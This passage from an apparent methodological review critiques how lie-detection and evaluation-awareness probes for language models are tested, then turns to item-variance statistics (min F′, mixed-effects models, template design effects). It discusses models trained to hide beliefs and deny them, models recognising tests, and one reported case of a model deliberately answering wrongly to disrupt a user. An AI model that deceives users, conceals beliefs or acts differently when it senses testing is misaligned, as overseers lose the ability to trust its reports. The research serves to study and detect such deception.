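| The car has never crashed, and Ruth wants the buyer to know its history. | honest truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
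| Ruth's brother crashed it last week without telling Ruth, who wants the buyer to know its history. | honest mistake | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It crashed before Ruth bought it. Ruth knows this and wants the buyer to think it never has. | misleading truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth crashed it last week and wants the buyer to think it never has. | lie | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three probes separate the lie from the honest truth perfectly. Only the falsehood probe scores high on the honest mistake, and only the intent probe scores high on the misleading truth. The third probe scores high on the lie but low on the other two statements, so it responds only when a statement is both false and meant to deceive.

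The correct pattern of responses depends on what the probe is for. A lie detector should respond only to the lie, whereas a deception detector should also respond to the misleading truth. The set can't show whether a lie probe responds to the facts or to Ruth's beliefs. A fifth case, in which Ruth wrongly believes that the car crashed last week and denies it, would show this. She would be trying to lie, but her statement would be true.

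Because the reply is the same in every version, its words can't explain a difference at the last token. But the backgrounds still differ, since only the first has no crash. A writer could fix this by adding that Ruth's previous car crashed. The two goals also use different words, so each needs several paraphrases. Even then, the set would only show how a model represents a character's intentions, and a model may represent its own deception differently.

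Deception datasets rarely contain honest mistakes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that the Liars' Bench dataset counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong something it otherwise gets right. This rule sensibly excludes errors from ignorance. But if the comparison group contains only correct answers, a probe that detects only falsehood could score as well as one that detects lying. Testing the probe on questions that the model gets wrong without any reason to lie would distinguish the two.

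*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a true but misleading reply. For example, the misleading reply to a question about what a hippopotamus eats describes what African predators hunt. Berger trained probes on ordinary true and false statements in three models, then measured how often the probes flagged each kind of reply as false. Each probe had two versions, one that used statements alone and one that used statements following a question.

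| Reply | Flagged when shown alone | Flagged when shown after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 79–84% | 65–84% |
| Misleading truth | 47–57% | 64–83% |
| Honest truth | 18–28% | 5–19% |

Berger concludes that truth probes can miss deception that involves no lie, and that training them on dialogue helps. The first conclusion is well supported for statements shown alone. However, the probes flagged misleading true statements at least about twice as often as honest answers, even without the questions that make them misleading. A true sentence about predators isn't misleading until someone has asked about hippos, so the statements must differ from the honest answers in some other way, perhaps in wording or subject. When the question was included, the probes may have been detecting that a reply didn't answer it. True, irrelevant replies that suggest nothing false would test this.

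### Instructions and role-play

Most deception datasets get a model to lie by instructing it to lie or by assigning it a character who would. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of instructions used to build a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. It attributes this to the probes detecting the intent to deceive, which the instructions convey. But the probes could also depend on the wording of the instructions. To distinguish the effect of intent from that of wording, a researcher would have to reword the instructions without changing the kind of deception they specify.

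von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the effect of the prompt more directly. They gave three models 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers to yes-or-no questions. Half the answers were correct and came from the model as an ordinary assistant, and half were wrong and came from a persona. The prompt alone therefore revealed which answers were false. In a second version, the researchers put both answers after the persona's prompt, so that it no longer did.

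They also built sets in which a possible confound is paired with wrong answers. In one, the model has to write its answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer follows this rule. For 7 + 6, the correct answer is given as (13) and the wrong one as [11]. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means that the probe always scores the wrong answer higher.

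| What the probe learned from | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the persona's prompt | Wrong answer follows the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the follow-up question *Did you lie?* | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
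| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes follow earlier work, and the last is new. All of them look useful with separate prompts, but the first two fall below chance with a shared prompt. The fourth and fifth, which were both trained on examples whose prompts didn't reveal the label, hardly change.

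The format test is harder to interpret because it compares only correct answers that break the format with wrong answers that follow it, leaving out the other two combinations. Suppose a probe's score is 1 for a correct answer plus 2 for following the format. The correct answer then scores 1 and the wrong one 2, so the AUROC is 0 even though the probe responds to truth. Adding (11), which would score 0, and [13], which would score 3, would reveal this. The low scores in the table therefore show that following instructions affects these probes more than truth does, but not that truth has no effect.

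The new probe's training data included correct and incorrect answers that followed an instruction to answer wrongly, so its perfect score on the format test is unsurprising. Its results on the personas are more impressive, because the personas were not in its training data. But the two answers can still differ in style. In one example, the assistant cites *expert consensus* that the Moon landing was real, while the conspiracy theorist begins *It's obvious*. Pairs of answers that differ only in the claim would rule out style as an explanation. Von Klinski and colleagues expect further confounds. In Gemma 4, the probe based on *Did you lie?* was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

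Training can also teach a model to lie without an instruction in the prompt. However, the training may have changed what the model believes, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore trained 13 models to hide beliefs that show in their written reasoning and affect what they do. One kind of model treats the user as female and uses feminine word endings when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Control questions have the same form but ask about something the model really doesn't know, such as the user's age.

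On prompted lies, the detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81% to 85%, averaged over lies and honest replies. On the trained models, this fell to between 50% and 65%. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. The other detectors may have done worse because they relied on instructions to lie, but the change in questions, from trivia to the model's own behaviour, may also explain part of the drop.

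Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known result. A 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and others had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Correcting an inconsistency in how the code set the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

### Recognising a test or its format

Researchers have also trained probes to detect whether a model encodes that it is being tested. They usually compare benchmark questions with ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as four options labelled A to D. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts independently. Devbunova used a program to rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used the first lines of dialogues from a comprehension test as casual test prompts. She matched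 the lengths of the benchmark questions and the original user requests, then trained one probe on those two groups and another on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test, using layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompt | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test prompt | 0.0% | 100.0% |
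| User request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications depend almost entirely on the format. It classified almost none of the user requests as tests after they were rewritten in academic style, so a formal tone wasn't enough to make it misclassify them.

Devbunova takes the second column as a sign that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt if the training data separates purpose from format. The evidence is limited, because each of the four groups has its own source. For example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the user requests in benchmark format and none of the test prompts, so a probe could use its writing style to tell them apart. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two collections of safety tests as a test, although a probe that had learned to recognise testing in general should have flagged at least some.

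Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to measure how well models themselves identify tests. Across 32 models, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both were good at recognising tests in benchmark format, but they also mistook nearly all the user requests in that format for tests. The researchers also report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts for which the models' own judgements were worse than chance. This suggests that the activations contain information the models don't use in their answers, but that information could still be about the source or style of the prompts.

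The wording that announces a test can determine the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. Noël derived a direction from each pair and scored it on 400 other prompts in four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Larger models tended to score higher with 21 of the pairs and lower with the other 15. For one way of announcing a test, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending only on which description of ordinary use it was paired with. Two published studies disagreed about the effect of size, and both of their results fall within the range Noël found.

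More task text wouldn't solve this. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, whereas directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine pairs of wordings, even on generous assumptions. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but results of both signs recurred in two other model families.

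The 400 scoring prompts also have a confound, because the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the rest are real user requests. Most researchers would recognise the test prompts at a glance. A classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as *choice* indicated a test, and words such as *write* indicated ordinary use. A probe's high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model represents being tested. Noël claims only that this measurement can't establish such a representation, not that models lack one.

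### Does control remove the thing to be measured?

One objection to all these designs is that a fixed template removes the setting in which deception matters. When a model completes a sentence about Ruth's car, a false answer serves no purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many examples in deception datasets may not be strategic deception, meaning an attempt to achieve something by giving someone a false belief. The model may instead be playing a character that it treats as fictional, or following an instruction. In an early version of one dataset, Gemma 3 27B deliberately gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be making a weapon, then openly told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan.

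Artificial scenarios can also look like tests. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see certain system prompts in real use. Three judged most prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question may have drawn attention to signs that the models would otherwise have ignored. Still, if the deceptive examples in a dataset look more like tests than the honest ones, a deception probe could be responding to that difference.

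Natural examples have the opposite weakness. Smith and colleagues point out that natural settings allow more explanations for the same behaviour, and that current models may rarely deceive strategically in them. But when a model acts as an agent, its actions can reveal beliefs that contradict what it tells people, which is better evidence of deception than a wrong answer in a quiz. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) takes a middle course, using prompts that tempt a model to deceive without telling it to, then matching honest and deceptive replies within each list of prompts.

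The four controlled versions of Ruth's reply can show whether a probe responds to falsehood or to intent. Natural transcripts can show how often it would raise a false alarm in a million ordinary conversations, which the controlled versions cannot, but a good score on them won't reveal which property the probe detects. Cooney and colleagues note that an auditor may still benefit from a detector that only picks up something correlated with lying, because other evidence can confirm or dismiss each alarm. But to conclude from the absence of alarms that a model has no hidden goal, the auditor would need to know that the probe responds to lying itself.

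## How far a result extends beyond the sentences tested

When Noël changed the wording used to announce a test in a prompt, the apparent effect of model size sometimes reversed. Even a well-controlled set of stimuli can mislead in this way, because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about plural nouns or lies in general, not just about the sentences they tested. They therefore need to know how much the result would change with other sentences.

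### Clark's argument

Herbert Clark, a psychologist, raised this problem in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Psychologists already compared an effect with the variation between participants to judge whether it would hold for people they hadn't tested. But they didn't compare it with the variation between words, so their statistics supported conclusions only about the words in the experiment.

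Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from earlier work by Coleman. Two experimenters compare how well people handle nouns and verbs, for instance how quickly they type them, when in reality there is no difference. Each draws random lists of nouns and verbs, but one happens to get easy nouns and the other easy verbs. Both test many people and find significant differences in opposite directions. Each result would replicate with new participants who saw the same lists, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

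Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusion covers only the cases tested, and random if those cases are a sample from a larger set. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, argue that language materials nearly always have to be a sample, because there are too many possible words and sentences to test them all. The same problem arises outside language research. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) points out that studies of racial attitudes use photographs of a few particular people but seldom account for this in the analysis.

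### Testing against people and words at once

Clark's solution starts with two analyses. The first averages over words and gives F1, which compares the difference between nouns and verbs with how much that difference varies from person to person. The second averages over people and gives F2, which compares the same difference with the variation between words. The two combine into

min F′ = F1·F2 / (F1 + F2)

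Suppose 20 people respond to 20 nouns and 20 verbs, with F1 = 9 and F2 = 5. Both are significant on their own (p = 0.007 and p = 0.03). But min F′ is 45/14 = 3.2, which gives p = 0.08, so the evidence for a general difference between nouns and verbs is weaker than either test suggests.

The formula is easier to understand upside down:

1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2

An F value is the size of an effect divided by an error term, so adding the reciprocals of F1 and F2 adds their error terms, one for people and one for words. This is why min F′ is always smaller than both F1 and F2.

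Most psycholinguists settled on the easier rule of accepting a result if F1 and F2 were both significant. The invented result above would pass. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, showed by simulation that this rule can still produce too many false positives. In extreme cases, using only one of the two tests produced at least ten times as many as intended. They also found that min F′ is too strict when words differ little or when people all show a similar effect. Schuurman (2011) describes a real experiment on whether reading a sentence affects later judgements of grammaticality. The effect of repeating the exact sentence rather than its structure was significant by F1 and marginal by F2, but not significant by min F′ (p = 0.195).

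### Mixed-effects models

Mixed-effects models have largely replaced these tests. They estimate the variation between people and between words in a single analysis of the individual responses. Baayen and colleagues give an artificial example in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word, after a short or long delay. One person's response to one word after the short delay took 475 milliseconds, which breaks down as

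475 ≈ 522.2 − 19 − 26.2 + 11 − 28.3 + 15.4

The fixed effects are the average response time after a long delay, 522.2 milliseconds, and the average speedup from a short delay, 19 milliseconds. The random effects are three adjustments for this person and this word. This person responds 26.2 milliseconds faster than average but gains 11 milliseconds less from the short delay, and people respond to this word 28.3 milliseconds faster than to the average word. The remaining number is noise. The program estimates how widely the adjustments vary and uses this to calculate how uncertain the average speedup of 19 milliseconds is.

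The adjustment of 11 is a random slope, which lets the effect differ between people. The adjustments of 26.2 and 28.3 are random intercepts, which only raise or lower a person's or word's responses overall.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) uses an imaginary test of two cat-food recipes to explain why random slopes matter. A simple test on 56 meals gives p = 0.09 in favour of the second recipe, but the same seven cats ate all of them. If the analysis allows some cats to eat more than others but doesn't allow their preferences to differ, it counts one cat's preference, repeated over four days, as four separate pieces of evidence. In simulations, leaving out slopes could produce very high false-positive rates when the effect varied between people or items. The paper recommends including every random effect that the design allows.

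Researchers cannot always include random slopes in their analysis. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats the model, the training language and the test language as random effects, and tests how the distance between two languages affects an intervention's result. The researchers started with all the random slopes and removed them until the program could fit the data, leaving only random intercepts. If distance matters more for some languages than for others, the paper's p-values may be too small.

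### Matching and counterbalancing

Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, agreed that requiring both F1 and F2 to be significant is a biased rule, but argued that the right test depends on the design. Clark's test suits an experiment that draws the words for each condition independently and at random. Psycholinguists usually match their words, or counterbalance them so that each word appears in both conditions for different people, which keeps one condition from having easier words than the other. If the analysis then counts the full variation between words as error, it may miss a real effect. Schuurman summarises their advice as using F1 alone after careful matching or counterbalancing, and min F′ otherwise.

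This advice is reasonable if the effect is about the same for every word. Counterbalancing cancels differences in how easy the words are, but not differences in how much the treatment changes the response to them. Suppose that 5 of 20 counterbalanced words show an effect of 40 milliseconds and the other 15 show none. Every participant will show an average effect of about 10 milliseconds, so F1 may be highly significant, although another 20 words might include only one that shows the effect. Raaijmakers discussed such cases in a later paper, *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003). A random slope for words accounts for this variation directly.

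The same applies to minimal pairs. Subtraction removes what the two sentences share, but the remaining difference can still vary from pair to pair, and a general conclusion has to account for that variation.

### When the participant is a model

A model with fixed weights always gives the same activations for the same text, so an experiment on one model has no variation between participants. The participant error term is therefore zero, so 1/F1 is zero and min F′ equals F2. The only remaining variation is between texts, which includes more than differences in word choice.

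Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often *mango* appeared in 20-item lists of *mango* and *peach*. Over 500 random lists, its accuracy was 48.2% when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. When the question came first but the words were *airedale* and *aspidistra*, accuracy was 29.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 lists, about 4 points, accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording or words, so it greatly understates the uncertainty about how well GPT-4 counted in general.

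If a study draws a conclusion about language models in general, the models it tests are also a sample, like the participants in a human experiment. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four small sizes of Pythia, using nine training runs per size with different random starts. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their position in the model varied more than their timing. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for ambiguous words. The ability to distinguish their meanings developed in much the same way in every run of the smallest Pythia model, but the layer containing the most important heads varied markedly between runs.

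A claim that models develop a certain kind of head may therefore extend to other models even if a claim about which layer it appears in doesn't. Showing that the head develops in other models would still take more evidence than these runs provide, because the runs share their training data and design, and models from different developers probably vary more.

### A thousand sentences from ten templates

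Templates make it easy to produce thousands of sentences, but sentences from the same template tend to produce similar responses. Survey statisticians measure how much information this loses with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of sentences per template, and ρ is the correlation between responses to sentences from the same template, which equals the share of the total variance that lies between templates. For 1,000 sentences from 10 templates, m is 100. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the sentences carry about as much information as 1,000/30.7 ≈ 33 independent ones. The standard error is √30.7 ≈ 5.5 times as large as it would be if calculated without accounting for the templates.

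Writing more sentences from the same templates hardly helps.

| Templates | Sentences per template | Total sentences | Equivalent independent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 33 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 105 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |

The value 0.3 is only an illustration. *AMEL* (2026), which examines how earlier messages affect language models' judgements, found that the item being judged accounted for 6.6% of the variance. If ρ were 0.066, the 1,000 sentences would be equivalent to about 133 independent ones. But the 6.6% comes from repeated judgements of the same item, and the correlation between a unit's responses to sentences from the same template could be very different. Researchers should estimate ρ from the quantity they report. For minimal pairs, this is the difference within each pair, which may vary much less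 between templates than the activations themselves.

A researcher with only one template, as in a single BLiMP set, can't estimate ρ. The design effect doesn't apply if the researcher wants to describe only the templates tested. *Independence and generalizability in linguistics* (Winter and Grice, 2021) makes the same distinction for dialects, which a researcher can treat as fixed when comparing particular dialects but not when drawing conclusions about dialects in general.

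Templates can also form groups. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences from several templates and identified the circuit for each sentence, meaning the most important connections in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. If a unit's response followed the same division, ten templates might provide little more information than two.

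The circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit from one sentence into another to make plural verbs more likely, but singular verbs became more likely instead. Training models with mostly zero weights made circuits for different templates overlap more, but it also made circuits for different tasks overlap more, so it didn't clearly solve the problem.

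Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since there are endless ways to phrase it. Low overlap between circuits does not show this on its own, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can carry out the same computation. Measuring how well a circuit from one template works on all the others would be more informative. Still, the results support Wu and colleagues' advice to test any claim about a task on new templates.

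### A biased choice of sentences

Random effects measure how much results vary among the sentences tested, but they can't show that the researcher left out an important kind of sentence. Suppose a unit stores the number of the first noun, and a researcher tests it with ten templates in which the subject always comes first. Changing the subject from singular to plural raises the activation by 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between templates. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.86 to 2.14, so the unit looks like a very reliable detector of plural subjects. But changing the subject's number would have no effect in sentences such as *Near the cabinets, the key*, where the first noun isn't the subject. Testing another hundred subject-first templates would narrow the interval without moving it closer to zero.

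Winter and Grice make a similar point about the claim that younger people swear more. A mixed-effects model can show whether a few individuals are responsible for the difference, but only if the data include who each speaker is. If the researcher counted only one swear word, no analysis can show whether younger people also use other swear words more.

A selection can also be biased by accident. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tests whether interpretability tools made for one model work on another. In the original run, the researchers took the first prompts in each list instead of drawing them at random. For film reviews, the small sets contained only positive reviews, and performance rose and fell misleadingly as the number of prompts grew. This pattern disappeared in the other four runs, which used random draws.

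Small random draws can still give unreliable results. With ten science questions, the average score ranged from 14% to 65% across the five runs. Repeating the draw revealed this variation but couldn't have corrected a bias affecting the whole pool of questions.

Filtering can introduce another bias. If a researcher keeps only sentences that the model completes correctly, the result may not apply to harder ones. Choosing words after seeing the responses is worse. Liben-Nowell and colleagues could find balanced lists this way that supported opposite conclusions. Including random effects in the analysis does not correct for either choice.

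### Controlled and natural materials

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether to write their stimuli or take them from ordinary language. The best argument for natural texts is that they resemble the language researchers want to draw conclusions about. A person who reads two hundred sentences about keys and cabinets may adopt a strategy that normal reading doesn't require. Natural texts also contain properties that the researcher hasn't thought of, and the same recordings can be used to test many hypotheses.

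Baayen (2004) notes in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* that controlled experiments often compare only extreme cases. In one of his simulations, comparing the highest and lowest 5% of a variable detected a straight-line effect 49% of the time, while a regression on the same number of randomly chosen items detected it only 22% of the time. But comparing extremes doesn't show what happens in the other 90% of the range, where the response might level off or reverse.

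When the variable had a correlated confound, however, regression on random items detected the effect in 89% of simulations, compared with 40% for a conventional analysis of matched groups. Much of this gap came from the analysis rather than the choice of words, since regression on the matched items reached 75%. The simulation also favoured regression because all the effects were linear and every relevant variable was included, which researchers can't assume with real text.

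That uncertainty is the best reason to control the stimuli. If the target variable and a confound have correlation r, a regression needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many observations to estimate the target's effect as precisely as it would without the correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, this is about five times as many. Running a language model on more text can solve this problem, but it can't correct a badly measured confound or reveal one that is missing from the analysis. Some useful combinations of variables are also too rare in natural text to affect the average. This is probably why removing unit 988 made a clear difference only on controlled sentences in the study by Lakretz and colleagues.

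Someone who prefers natural text could correctly reply that the unit therefore matters little for most reading. Researchers can use the controlled test to find out what the unit does and the corpus to measure how often it makes a difference.

Brain research shows how hard it can be to separate explanations with natural text. Abdou describes a disagreement about whether readers' expectations depend on sentence structure or just on the preceding sequence of words. One study of electrical brain responses found that structure wasn't necessarily needed, while a brain-scan study found that grammatical measures improved predictions. A later study of electrical responses in people listening to a chapter of *Alice in Wonderland* also found a contribution from structure. The two kinds of prediction are often similar in ordinary text, so a small difference in measurement could decide which one appears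 to do better.

One way researchers have combined the two approaches is to keep the text natural and control the comparison in the analysis. Abdou describes a study that compared two models on the same chapter, one that builds phrase structure and one that only processes words in order. The phrase-structure model predicted brain activity better in two areas of the left hemisphere. This is a cleaner comparison than a single correlation with grammar, although the models may also differ in other ways.

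Researchers can also edit natural text. The Natural Stories Corpus, which Trott used, contains ten stories that its creators edited to include more rare constructions while keeping them readable. Tikhomirova and Wulff put chosen words into sentences from the web. Antonello and colleagues instead used natural stories to form explanations, then wrote new stories to test those explanations. With a language model, it is practical to repeat this last design many times, and researchers can use each failure on natural text to choose the next set of controlled sentences.

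### Testing on new templates and natural text

A researcher who uses half the sentences to select units should test those units on different templates as well as different words. If both halves use the same templates, a unit that responds to a template's structure will pass. In the agreement study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the selected units overlapped far less between collections than between two halves of the same collection. It helps to test three combinations separately: new words in old templates, old words in new templates, and new words in new templates. If a unit passes only the first test, its response probably depends on the template.

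Researchers should choose the number of templates before the number of sentences. If results for sentences from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, 30 templates can't provide more information than 100 independent sentences, however many sentences they produce. The templates also need to differ in ways that could affect the results, such as noun order, sentence length and the position of the target word.

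Results for each template should appear alongside the average. Suppose one unit shows a difference of 0.5 in each of six templates, while another shows 2.5 in one template and 0.1 in the other five. Both average 0.5, but the second unit probably responds to something specific to one template. A mixed-effects model can summarise this variation if it includes both the template and the item within the template. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same structure for comparing models on related test questions, and warns that including only the group of related questions, without the individual question, loses the benefit of giving every model the same questions.

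Before looking at any activations, the researcher should write down the source of the words, the matching tolerances, the random seed, the token at which to measure and the rule for selecting units. This plan should also include any rule that depends on the model's answers, such as excluding sentences it gets wrong, and the number of sentences the rule removes. Changes are sometimes necessary after seeing the activations, but the researcher then needs new templates to test the revised rule.

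Finally, the researcher should test the unit on text that nobody wrote for the experiment. For a unit that seems to detect plural subjects, this means taking random sentences from several corpora, labelling each subject as singular or plural, and measuring how often the unit responds to each kind. Results can differ between corpora, as they did for the neurons in BERT, so they should be reported separately for each corpus. If the unit separates the two kinds of subject in 95% of template sentences but only 60% of corpus sentences, the researcher should examine the errors next. Nearly all of them might occur in sentences with a long phrase before the subject, for example, and the researcher can then write matched sentences with and without that phrase.
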